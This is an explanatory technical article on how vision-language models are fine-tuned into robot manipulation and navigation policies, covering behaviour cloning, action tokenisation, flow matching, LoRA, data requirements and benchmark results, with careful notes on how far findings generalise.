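# Fine-tuning vision-language models for robots, and how far the results generalise to open-ended tasks

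## What it means to fine-tune a vision-language model for a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Engineers build one by fine-tuning a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text from the web that takes both as input and produces text. Fine-tuning continues the VLM's training on recordings of robots doing tasks, until it produces movements as well as, or instead of, words. Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in July 2023 with its RT-2 system. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that the field has since produced open models that fit on one consumer graphics card and proprietary ones that clean homes that were not in their training data.

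The recordings still cover a limited set of tasks and places, such as test kitchens. People at home will ask for other tasks, often in one vague sentence. How well a robot handles such a request depends a good deal on what is new about it.

### Pretraining, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

Developers pretrain a vision-language model (VLM) by having it predict text. They give it an image with a question or the start of a caption, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct next token, a word or piece of a word, more probable. To fine-tune the model, they start from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones and continue training on a smaller set of examples of the intended task. Researchers call the pretrained VLM inside a vision-language-action model (VLA) its backbone.

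For a robot, those examples are usually demonstrations. A person steers the robot remotely through a task while a computer records the camera images and the command sent to the robot at each moment. Somebody then labels the recording with an instruction, such as "pick iced tea can". The aim is a policy, which maps the robot's observations and instruction to its next action. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) treats the policy as a probability distribution π(a | x, i) over possible actions a, given the images x so far and the instruction i.

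Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to learn such a policy, and *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, traces it to work that Pomerleau published in 1988. At each recorded moment, the training program looks up the probability that the policy gave to the action the demonstrator actually took, and computes the loss

L = −log π(a | x, i)

The loss is zero if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss over many recorded moments, then repeats.

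The formula doesn't measure whether the robot lifted the can. This is convenient, because nobody has to define a numerical reward or let an untrained robot experiment with real objects. But it also means that training corrects the policy only on the kinds of images that the demonstrators' actions produced. When the robot acts on its own, a small mistake can put it in a position that no demonstration covers. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) identifies it as a primary obstacle to trustworthy use of cloned policies.

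Behaviour cloning also suits VLMs well. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *RT-2* that if engineers write each movement as a short string of tokens, a VLM can learn to predict the demonstrator's action with the same loss it uses to predict the next token. They could therefore fine-tune an existing VLM into a robot policy without adding new parameters.

### Why web data looked worth having

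Robot demonstrations take a lot of time and equipment to collect. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) opens with the usual example, Google's RT-1 system of December 2022. Collecting its training data took 13 robots and 17 months and yielded about 130,000 episodes, or roughly 20 per robot per day. The data covers one type of robot working in segments of office kitchen, with 744 distinct instructions, most of which combine a handful of verbs (pick, move, place, knock over, open, close) with cans, snack packets and fruit.

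The main image-and-text collection behind RT-2's backbones held around 10 billion pairs in 109 languages, of which the developers kept about 1 billion for training. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg converts the words and images used to train a contemporary VLM into time and gets a figure on the order of 100,000 years. Robot collections have grown since RT-1, but Kadam and Parsa report only 10,000 to 20,000 hours for recent leading systems, and 20,000 hours is a little over two years. Goldberg's conversion is loose, and an hour of reading is surely less useful to a robot than an hour of grasping, but it seems unlikely that correcting for this would close the gap.

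Researchers hoped that web data and robot recordings would each supply what the other lacked. Photographs and captions from the web already cover mugs of most shapes, in most kinds of light and under most of their names, so the robot recordings would mainly have to teach the movements. The RT-2 team expected nouns, relations and visual concepts to carry over from the web, but did not expect web data to give a robot new motions, since captions contain no motor commands.

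### From RT-1 to RT-2

RT-1 was a small network of 35 million parameters that used a pretrained image classifier and a pretrained sentence encoder rather than a VLM, and learned the rest from demonstrations. It carried out 97% of more than 200 instructions from its training set. Its success rate was 76% on 21 new instructions, which recombined verbs and objects it had seen separately, and 59% in new kitchens or on unfamiliar counter surfaces. When trained only on recordings from a different robot arm, it scored 0% on the team's own robots.

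*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, March 2023) used a pretrained language model to direct low-level robot policies. The model took images and text as input but output only text. Only 8.9% of the examples in its training mixture concerned robots, and the largest version had 562 billion parameters. For a request like "I spilled my drink, can you bring me something to clean it up?", PaLM-E had to write a plan one step at a time (find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user). A separate low-level policy, RT-1 in the kitchen experiments, moved the arm.

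The broad training mixture improved planning. In one simulated domain, a robot had to grasp and stack objects, with 320 examples for each of two planning tasks. A version of the model trained on that domain alone succeeded in about 31% of cases on one task and 33% on the other. Adding the web data and the other robots' data raised both figures to about 74%. However, a plan could use only the small set of skills that the low-level policies already had, and those policies did not benefit from what the language model had learned from the web.

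RT-2 removed the division by fine-tuning two VLMs, the 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X and a 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E, on demonstrations from the RT-1 collection. The training data also included the original web data, a practice known as co-training (the paper's term is co-fine-tuning). In use, the model received a camera image and a question of the form "what action should the robot take to…", and it answered with a string of numbers for how far to shift and turn the gripper and how wide to open it. The robot made that small movement, took a new picture and repeated the cycle. The largest version ran in a data centre and completed one to three cycles a second.

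Pretraining made no difference on instructions from the training set, where the two versions of RT-2 scored 91% and 93% and RT-1 scored 92%. It helped with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where both versions of RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 averaged 32%. These results were uneven, though, with the PaLI-X version scoring 96% on the easier new backgrounds but 35% at an office desk with monitors, the hardest of the new environments.

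The team also tested symbols and references that appeared nowhere in the robot data, with instructions such as "move coke can near 3" and "push coke can on top of heart". Here the PaLI-X version scored 82% and RT-1 16%. The PaLM-E version scored only 36%, so the choice of backbone mattered a good deal. In the best-known case, the robot moved a can of cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared in none of its demonstrations. Karol Hausman, then on the team, later called it "the moment where it clicked for us", according to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026). Across all three celebrity instructions, with five attempts each, the success rate was 53%. That is well above RT-1's 20%, but the sample is small and the robot still failed almost half the time.

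To see how much of this came from pretraining, Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version three ways and tested each on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The average success rate was 9% when training started from random parameters, 42% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 44% with web data mixed in. The jump from 9% to 42% probably overstates the benefit of pretraining, because 130,000 episodes are too few to train a network of that size well from scratch. RT-1, which is smaller and has no VLM, got 32% on the same kind of test and seems a fairer baseline. Mixing in web data helped little at this size, but the gain grew to roughly ten points at 55 billion parameters. The team thought the web data kept the model from forgetting what it had learned earlier, and He and Xu likewise warn that fine-tuning on actions can erode the semantic abilities that make a VLM attractive.

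RT-2 showed no new movements, as the team had expected. It could only apply the motions in its demonstrations to new objects and new words. It did badly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel, and grasping an object by a particular part, such as its handle.

### Kinds of generalisation

Researchers say a policy generalises when it works on cases outside its training data. They call a case out of distribution when it differs from that data in a respect they can name, such as the lighting or the task. RT-2's results suggest considering each kind of difference separately. Suppose engineers fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of a one-armed robot putting mugs in a dishwasher, all recorded in a few test kitchens. They then install the robot in a family's home, where somebody tells it to clean up after breakfast.

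| Kind of generalisation | What is new | At the breakfast table |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | The scene looks different, but the right movements are the same | Low sun falls across a counter of an unfamiliar colour |
| Semantic | The words, or the objects they refer to | Someone says "the thing I had my coffee in", or asks for a glass |
| Behavioural | The movements needed | A mug lies on its side, and the usual grip will not lift it |
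| New task | The goal itself | The table needs wiping |
| New embodiment | The robot's body | The family's robot has two arms and a different gripper |
| Longer horizon | The number of steps that depend on one another | The robot must clear, scrape, load, put the milk away and wipe, and keep track of what it has done |

The first three rows follow *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), which classifies changes by what they affect. A change is visual if it alters the robot's starting image, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. Replacing the mug with a cereal bowl changes the image, the instruction and the grip needed, so it counts as all three, although many researchers would call a new object a test of semantic generalisation when the main question is whether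 the robot can identify the object the speaker means. A new verb such as "wipe" is semantic and behavioural, and a new robot arm is visual and behavioural. The taxonomy leaves out forms of generalisation specific to long tasks, such as doing the steps in another order.

The distinctions matter because a policy that is good at one kind of generalisation is not necessarily good at the others. When Gao and colleagues compared open models on a real robot, scores on different visual changes rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84, but scores on changes from different categories had an average correlation of 0.02. Scores on different semantic changes were also nearly uncorrelated (−0.07), so a model that handled a reworded instruction well was no more likely to pick out an object by its colour. These correlations rest on a small number of models, and the exact values may not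 be reliable. Still, the claim that a robot generalises is close to meaningless unless it specifies which kinds of change the robot can handle.

"Clean up after breakfast" involves every row of the table. It is a long-horizon task, with many dependent steps over several minutes. It is also open-ended, because nobody fixed the goal, the objects or the steps in advance. For example, the family has not said whether to throw away half a slice of toast. A robot could pass a separate test for each row and still fail this task, because it would have to handle all the difficulties together.

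The choice of score also matters on a task this long. The full success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot meets every condition of the goal, while a partial-credit score is the share of the goal's conditions that the robot meets. If a robot deals with nine of ten breakfast items, the attempt counts as a failure under the first measure and scores 90% under the second.

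## Fine-tuning for manipulation

Most engineers now download a VLA that a company or laboratory has already trained on recordings from many robots, and fine-tune it again for their own arm, cameras and tasks. Few start from a VLM that has not been trained on robot data, as the RT-2 team did. Both rounds of training require choosing a backbone, a format for the robot's movements, a set of demonstrations, and which parameters to change.

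### The backbone, the action space and the demonstrations

Backbones have shrunk since RT-2, whose largest version had 55 billion parameters. Most of the open models that followed have 2 to 7 billion, so they can run on a single graphics card near the robot.

Engineers then define the action space, the list of numbers that the policy outputs at each moment. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026) adapted a VLA called π0 to the UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, using one number for each joint and one for the gripper. Another option is to use the gripper's position and rotation in space. Either choice allows absolute values or changes from the current position. Recordings that follow different conventions must be converted before they can be combined. To combine ten open datasets in *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues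 converted 972,247 recordings to absolute coordinates with one notation for rotations.

The training program also rescales each number by its average and spread in the dataset, so that a joint angle and a gripper opening count about equally in the loss. At deployment, the robot's software has to undo this with the same statistics. It also has to keep the numbers in the same order and connect each camera to the same input, as Skrodelis (2026) points out in *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment*. A mistake in any of these steps may make the robot move smoothly to the wrong place without an error message.

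To collect demonstrations, Ferchau and colleagues built a 3D-printed copy of the arm with the same joints. An operator moved the copy by hand and the real arm followed. They recorded 200 demonstrations for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a bolt into a hexagonal recess. The recordings total about 5.5 hours, an average of 25 seconds each.

The wording of the labels also affects performance. In the recordings that Hu and colleagues selected for relabelling, the original instructions averaged nine words and mostly stated the goal. The team wrote new ones of about 97 words, with details such as which arm to use and where to grip. On a real two-armed robot, a policy trained on an equal mix of short and detailed instructions scored 62.7 out of 100 and violated the instruction in 12% of cases, compared with 49.9 and 34% for a policy trained on short instructions alone.

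### Movements as tokens

RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, both represent each movement as a string of tokens. Suppose the gripper can move between −5 cm and +5 cm sideways in one step. Dividing that range into 256 equal parts gives bins 0.39 mm wide. A recorded movement of +1.2 cm falls in bin 158, counting from 0, so training raises the probability of the token for that bin. When the model later outputs that token, the robot's software converts it to the middle of the bin, 1.19 cm.

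The rounding error is at most 0.2 mm, which is harmless for picking up a mug. Speed is a bigger problem. An arm that makes 50 movements a second, each described by seven numbers, needs 350 tokens a second, and the model generates tokens one at a time. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports that OpenVLA manages three to five movements a second. That is at most 35 tokens a second. High movement rates also make training less informative, because successive movements are so alike that the model can predict most tokens by repeating earlier ones.

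FAST, a tokeniser that the company Physical Intelligence published in 2025, compresses the movements before the model learns to predict them. It processes a stretch of movement at once, such as one second with 50 values for each of the seven numbers. A discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites each set of 50 values as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. Arms move smoothly, so a few slow waves capture nearly all the movement. FAST rounds the size of each wave to a whole number, and most of the fast waves become zero. It then lists these whole numbers, slowest waves first, and replaces common sequences, including runs of zeros, with single tokens.

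The 350 tokens might shrink to a few dozen, losing some fine, quick detail. Skrodelis reports that FAST cuts training time by up to a factor of five, but the model still has to generate the remaining tokens one at a time.

### Movements as continuous numbers

A network can also output the numbers directly. The simplest way is to train it to minimise the average absolute difference from the demonstrator's movement, which is called L1 regression. This can fail when demonstrators solve a task in different ways. If half reach around the left of a bowl and half around the right, a movement straight into the bowl has the same average error as going around either side.

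Flow matching, which π0 uses, deals with this by starting from random noise and turning it into a movement. Let A be the recorded series of movements, o the robot's observations and instruction, and ε a series of random numbers of the same size as A. The training program picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the noise with the recording:

A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

It then computes the loss

L = E ‖v(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

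Here v is the network's output, a velocity that gives the direction and distance to move the mixture. The target is A − ε, the straight line from the noise to the recorded movement. The double bars with the square mean squaring the error in each number and adding up the results. E is the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ.

In a one-number example, the recorded movement is 2 cm, the noise is −1 cm and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25 cm, and the correct velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3. If the network outputs 2.5, the loss is (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25.

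When the robot acts on its own, there is no recorded movement to use, so the software starts with pure noise. The network predicts a velocity, the software moves the numbers a fraction of the way in that direction, and the process repeats, for example in ten steps of one tenth each. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the robot may go left around the bowl on one attempt and right on the next without averaging the two. Diffusion, an older method related to flow matching, also refines noise but usually needs more steps.

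Running a whole VLM at every step would be slow, so developers attach an action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's features into movements. In π0, the backbone has about 3 billion parameters and the action expert has 300 million. The backbone processes the images and instruction once, and only the action expert runs repeatedly.

These models also predict a chunk of future movements instead of a single one. This practice, called action chunking, comes from ACT, a small task-specific network from 2023. Errors have fewer chances to build up because the model makes fewer decisions, and the robot can keep moving while the network computes. Usually the robot carries out only the first part of a chunk, then takes new pictures and gets a new chunk from the model, which makes the process a closed loop. However, chunking slows the robot's reactions. If a robot making 50 movements a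 second carries out 25 of them before taking new pictures, and a mug slips just after the last picture, the robot continues the planned movements for half a second.

### From OpenVLA to GR00T

Four models from 2024 and 2025 introduced or popularised most of what current open systems use. Most of the figures below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Size | How it produces movements | Robot data in pretraining | Speed |
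|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 7 billion parameters | One token at a time | Nearly 1 million demonstrations | 3 to 5 movements a second |
| π0 (2024) | 3 billion, plus a 300-million action expert | Flow matching, in chunks | Over 10,000 hours from seven kinds of robot | Up to 50 movements a second |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 7 billion | A whole chunk at once, trained with L1 regression | Same as OpenVLA | About 43 times OpenVLA's on a two-armed robot |
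| SmolVLA (2025) | 450 million | Flow matching, in chunks | Fewer than 30,000 episodes from community datasets | Computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one |

OpenVLA-OFT is mainly a new way of fine-tuning OpenVLA, and it is faster because it changes how the network outputs movements, not because the network is smaller. SmolVLA is a smaller VLA, designed so that people could train and run it on ordinary hardware.

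GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, is a typical open model of 2026. It combines a 2-billion-parameter VLM with a 32-layer network that refines noise into movements, an overall design close to that of π0. The main change is the pretraining data, which consists of 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working, with wrist cameras and hand tracking. The previous version learned from a few thousand hours of robot demonstrations. NVIDIA reports that increasing the amount of human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. Developers can collect far more of this video than robot demonstrations because filming people does not require a robot.

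NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 in November 2026 and planned to release its weights in December. The model predicts future camera images together with the robot's movements, a design called a world action model. Predicting images lets it learn from ordinary video, which contains no motor commands. Its pretraining used about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of robot demonstrations, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

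### Which parameters to train

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. For π0 this takes 36.2 GiB of graphics memory just for the parameters and the optimiser's records, which is more than most consumer cards have. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It leaves a layer's pretrained weights W₀ as they are and adds a small correction:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Here x is the layer's input, h its output and α a scaling factor. Training changes only B and A, which are two narrow tables of numbers. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A 2,048 by 2,048 table W₀ holds about 4.2 million numbers, while B and A at rank 32 together hold about 131,000, or about 3% as many.

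On their four assembly tasks, Ferchau and colleagues found no significant difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA at any rank from 8 to 256. Full fine-tuning had a partial-credit score of 76%, and rank 32 came within two points of it while using 10.8 GiB. With 80 attempts per configuration, the margins of error were seven or eight points, so they could have missed a modest difference. A rank-32 correction could account for only about 57% of the change that full fine-tuning made to the weights in the action expert's main layers, and 37% in the VLM's. Much of that change apparently makes no difference to these tasks.

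This version of LoRA still trained the vision encoder, the part of the VLM that processes images, in full. Using low-rank adapters there too lowered the score to 43%, and freezing the vision encoder lowered it to 14%. Freezing the whole VLM and training only the action expert gave 15%. Adapting to a new arm with new cameras seems to require changing how the model processes images as well as how it controls the arm.

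The effect of freezing the VLM during fine-tuning varies by model. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On the longer tasks, freezing cut the success rate of π0 from 85% to 30%, and that of its successor π0.5 from 98% to 47%. It never lowered the success rate of GR00T N1.5, N1.6 or N1.7 by more than six points. This is probably because NVIDIA had kept GR00T's VLM largely frozen during robot pretraining, so the action module had learned to work with fixed features, while Physical Intelligence had trained both parts of the π models together. The two families also differ in data and architecture, so the comparison cannot prove this explanation.

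Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, recommended the opposite for π0.5 itself. They adapted it in simulation to a hand with 16 joints, which had to press a button on a coffee machine and screw in a light bulb. They first fine-tuned it on a few dozen demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. During reinforcement learning, they left the VLA unchanged and trained a small extra network to choose the starting noise.

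Training only the action expert worked best here, with 95% to 100% success at the positions used in reinforcement learning. At one checkpoint on the light-bulb task, it also reached 88% at new positions, where every other method scored 33% or less. LoRA did worst. Success before reinforcement learning did not predict success afterwards, so a team that plans to add this stage could pick the wrong settings by testing too early. The results come from one fine-tuning run per method, and some early versions turned the bulb with the palm instead of grasping it. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to train the whole VLM, or at least its vision encoder, when adapting π0 or π0.5 by behaviour cloning alone. Freezing the VLM seems worth considering for GR00T or before this kind of reinforcement learning.

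### How much data a new task takes

How well a model performs after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations varies widely with the starting model. Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned several vision-language-action models on 50 demonstrations, an average of five for each of ten short simulated tasks. Success rates on tasks that differed in the layout of objects were 94% for π0.5, 73% for GR00T N1.5, 63% for π0 and 31% for GR00T N1.6. With all 432 available demonstrations, all four scored between 97% and 99%, so a comparison on the full dataset would have hidden the differences.

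The gap was larger on long tasks, where π0.5 did better with 25 demonstrations (64%) than π0 did with 100 (50%). Newer models were not always easier to adapt. GR00T N1.5 beat both of its successors on the short tasks at every amount of data tested, although NVIDIA reports that each version has better general abilities than the last.

NVIDIA's figures for GR00T 2 are even more optimistic. On 50 tasks that the target robot had never done, NVIDIA reports average success of 40% with no demonstrations, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Recording five demonstrations takes less than three minutes, and fine-tuning takes about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. NVIDIA selected the tasks and reported the results itself, and outside checks are rare in this field. He and Xu graded claims from 185 papers on transfer in robot learning and found no independent replication of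 any claim.

Independent real-robot studies have generally needed more demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 for each of three household tasks: wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot and unzipping a bag. Every model they tried failed at a fourth task, folding a pair of shorts twice, when trained on 100 demonstrations. With 200, π0 succeeded in 52% of attempts and the others still scored zero. Skrodelis, however, adapted π0.5 to a UR5e for a tabletop pick-and-place task, tried datasets of up to 50 demonstrations and got the best results with 10.

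The amount of training varies even more than the amount of data. NVIDIA's example command for GR00T N1.7 runs 2,000 steps with 32 samples each. *PointWAM* (2026) trains its GR00T N1.6 baseline for 30,000 steps with 256 samples each on every single-arm task, which is 120 times as many samples. The loss doesn't measure whether the robot succeeds, so it gives limited guidance on when to stop training. Skrodelis trained 87 checkpoints (saved versions of the network) and tested on the robot before finding a policy that worked.

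### Mismatched cameras, near misses and drift

A VLA usually fails on a new robot without fine-tuning, even when its pretraining included the same kind of arm. Physical Intelligence had trained π0 on data from several robots, including a UR5e, but before fine-tuning the model completed none of the steps in Ferchau's tasks. Skrodelis collected four earlier studies of VLAs used without fine-tuning. Three reported no success, and in the fourth, a version of π0 already fine-tuned for the same model of arm had a partial-credit score of about 42%.

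Fine-tuning fixes the mismatch only for the setup in the demonstrations. Skrodelis's policy reached 80% partial credit in that setup. Across 17 altered conditions, based on the taxonomy of Gao and colleagues, it averaged 40% and never completed the task. Moving the wrist camera reduced performance more than moving the shoulder camera, perhaps because the wrist camera provides the close-up view for grasping. Changing the gripper had a smaller effect. The policy followed instructions poorly, so it had probably learned the usual movement more than the meaning of the words.

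Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows what pretraining contributes after such an adaptation. On a real two-armed robot, they tested π0, OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, RDT-1B, as well as ACT, which is not pretrained on robot data and takes no instructions. The table gives average success on the four household tasks, with 200 demonstrations for the shorts task.

| Model | Familiar objects and positions | Familiar objects, random positions | New objects, random positions |
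|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

ACT and π0 are the fairest pair to compare, because each learned one task at a time from the same demonstrations. On the dish and sponge tasks, ACT did about as well as π0 in familiar conditions, scoring 86% and 85%, compared with 87% and 83% for π0. With new objects in random positions, ACT fell to 12% and 10%, while π0 scored 81% and 73%. The comparison of RT-1 and RT-2 showed the same pattern. Pretraining also helped with the difficult movements here, since only π0 ever folded the shorts.

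The low scores of OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained these two models on all the tasks together, and trained OpenVLA-OFT with only two samples per step. OpenVLA-OFT scored between 51% and 100% on the same type of robot in a study by its developers, so the training probably explains part of the difference. The exact percentages may also be unreliable, because Zhang and colleagues report 50 attempts per task, which cannot produce odd-numbered percentages such as 87%.

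Zhang and colleagues classified 180 failures, most of which were mechanical. The largest group (32%) were near-miss grasps, in which the gripper closed slightly too far to one side, too high or at the wrong angle. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but then often missed the object by less than a centimetre. In another 18% of failures, the gripper opened too early or too late, so a sponge might land on the rim of the pot. Drift caused 15%. Small errors accumulated over a long movement, often while the robot's arm or the cloth blocked the view. In 10%, the robot did something it wasn't told to do, such as starting to wipe the dish when instructed to put the sponge in the pot.

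Longer instructions made even the first step less reliable. In a simulation with coloured cubes, π0 without further fine-tuning picked up the blue cube in about 75% of attempts when told only to do that. When told to put the blue cube on the red one, it picked up the blue cube in only about 35% of attempts and never completed a stack.

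## Fine-tuning for navigation and dialogue in the home

Unlike a robot arm on a workbench, a household robot has to find its way around a home and deal with people who give directions, change their minds and leave out details. Engineers fine-tune VLMs for both. For navigation, they rely mainly on simulated houses, where a computer can produce millions of training examples without anybody steering a robot.

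### Following directions in scanned houses

The standard test is still Room-to-Room (R2R), which *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced. It uses panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. Paid online workers wrote directions for 7,189 routes through these buildings, with an average length of 10 metres. They produced 21,567 instructions of about 29 words each, in the style of "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed."

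A simulated robot, or agent, receives one instruction and the view from its starting point. At each step it turns, jumps to a neighbouring photograph or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal.

To measure generalisation, the developers split the instructions by building. Agents train on 14,025 instructions in 61 buildings. The "seen" test has 1,020 other instructions from the same buildings, the "unseen" test has 2,349 from 11 new buildings, and the final test uses the remaining 18 buildings. The best model of 2017 succeeded on 38.6% of the seen test and 21.8% of the unseen test. An agent that picked a random direction and kept walking succeeded on 16.3% of the unseen test, so the model had learned rather little that it could use in a new building. People reached the goal in 86.4% of attempts in the final test.

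Jumping between photographs makes navigation much easier. The agent cannot bump into a sofa, it always knows exactly where it is, and it can only stand where a photographer put a camera. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) moved the routes into 3D reconstructions of the same buildings, where the agent can only move forward 25 cm, turn 15 degrees or stop. They called this setting VLN-CE (vision-and-language navigation in continuous environments), and R2R-CE is the version of R2R that runs in it. About 77% of the routes could be converted. A route that had taken four to six jumps now took about 56 actions, and the success rate of an agent that walks in a random direction fell to about 3%.

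Krantz and colleagues' best model succeeded in 37% of attempts in buildings it had seen in training and 32% in unseen ones. They also trained a simpler model with and without the instructions. In unseen buildings, it succeeded in 20% of attempts with them and 17% without. It had apparently learned where routes through houses tend to go, and made little use of the instructions.

*Room-Across-Room* (2020) introduced RxR, a larger dataset with 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. Its 16,500 routes are longer and more varied, and its instructions mention more landmarks. Researchers also use a continuous version called RxR-CE.

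All these buildings are an easy sample of homes. The R2R paper warned that most of the living spaces were spotlessly tidy and often luxurious, with very few people or animals. Nothing in the buildings moves. A good score in unseen buildings therefore shows that a model can cope with another tidy, empty house, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can cope with a cluttered home where people and animals move around.

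### Success weighted by path length

A success rate ignores how long the robot wandered before it arrived. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out a working group's recommendations for scoring navigation, including success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of attempts. For attempt i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. If the robot takes a 12-metre route to the goal when the shortest is 8 metres, the attempt scores 8/12, or about 0.67. A failed attempt scores 0, so one such success and one failure average to an SPL of about 0.33.

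SPL penalises a robot for following directions that take a longer route than necessary, so papers on RxR often add a score for how closely the robot's path matches the one described.

Stopping is part of the task too. According to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), the same working group recommended that the agent issue a "stop" action to show that it has finished. Many papers also report the oracle success rate, which counts an attempt if the agent came within 3 metres of the goal at any point. The difference between this rate and the ordinary success rate shows how often an agent walked past its goal or stopped too late.

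### From video to moves

A navigation model needs a memory, because it can't follow an instruction such as "Take the second door on the left" from the current picture alone. *NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning a VLM that accepts video. The model receives everything the robot's camera has recorded since the start of the task, and needs no map or depth sensor.

Long videos are difficult to process because the vision encoder produces 256 tokens for each frame, or 76,800 for 300 frames. NaVid reduces this total to about 1,560 by compressing the current frame to 64 tokens and each earlier frame to 4, and adding one token per frame for information relevant to the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the earlier frames with written descriptions, success on R2R-CE fell from 37.4% to 23.5%, even though the model still received the current frame.

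*Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published ten months later, compresses older frames more than recent ones. It keeps 4 tokens for each of the last 64 frames and one for each frame before that, and merges old frames that look nearly alike. The same 300 frames need at most 555 tokens. Adding memory raised the success rate for following directions from 9.6% with only the current frame to 39.7% with recent frames and 48.7% with older ones as well.

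These models also differ in how they express a move. NaVid writes a phrase such as "move forward 75 cm", and a short program extracts the action and the distance. NaVid takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per action. Uni-NaVid outputs four moves at a time in about 0.2 seconds, the navigation equivalent of action chunking. Each move is a 25 cm step, a 30-degree turn or a stop. Speed still varies widely among recent models. *GuidedNav* (2026) reports 11.4 moves a second for one single-camera model and 1.1 for another.

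NaVILA (Cheng, Kautz and colleagues, 2024) is for legged robots. Its VLM also writes short phrases, but a separate locomotion policy turns them into movements of the robot's 12 leg joints. The team trained this policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, and it uses a laser scanner to avoid obstacles. Engineers can put the same VLM on a different robot by replacing only the locomotion policy.

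Another option is a waypoint, a position for the robot to head for. A version of NaVid that output positions and headings directly never succeeded. But *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which handles both manipulation and navigation, steers by waypoints along a predicted path and succeeds in 57.5% of attempts on R2R-CE in unseen buildings, so the format evidently can work with a suitable model and training. Small models also seem sensitive to the output format. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), the same trained weights scored 27.3% on RxR-CE with one format and 41.2% with another.

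### The training mixture

Behaviour cloning causes covariate shift in navigation too. One wrong turn can take the robot into a room that no training route visits. This is easy to remedy in simulation, because the simulator can compute the shortest path to the goal from anywhere in the building. NaVid first trained its model on 320,000 steps from correct routes, then let the model navigate by itself, mistakes included, and recorded another 180,000 steps with the correct next move as the label. This procedure, called DAgger, would be laborious for manipulation, where a person usually has to supply each correction.

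NaVid's training mixture also included 10,000 examples in which the model wrote directions for a given video, and 763,000 samples of web data. On R2R-CE, success fell from 37.4% to 34.2% without the DAgger steps, to 31.1% without the direction-writing examples, and to 24.7% without the additional tasks and web data.

Uni-NaVid was trained on a much larger mixture, with 3.6 million navigation samples from 861 simulated scenes and 2.3 million samples of video questions and captions. The navigation samples covered following directions, finding an object, following a person and answering questions about a building. Without the video questions, the model's accuracy in answering questions about buildings fell from 47.3% to 1.2%. More navigation data helped on every task, but the gains shrank between 3 and 6 million samples. The developers suspected this was because the simulators lacked variety.

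For variety, Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 YouTube videos that people had filmed while walking through places, and cut them into 20,000 routes. They used software to estimate how the camera had moved, which gave them the steps in each route, and a VLM and a language model to write matching directions.

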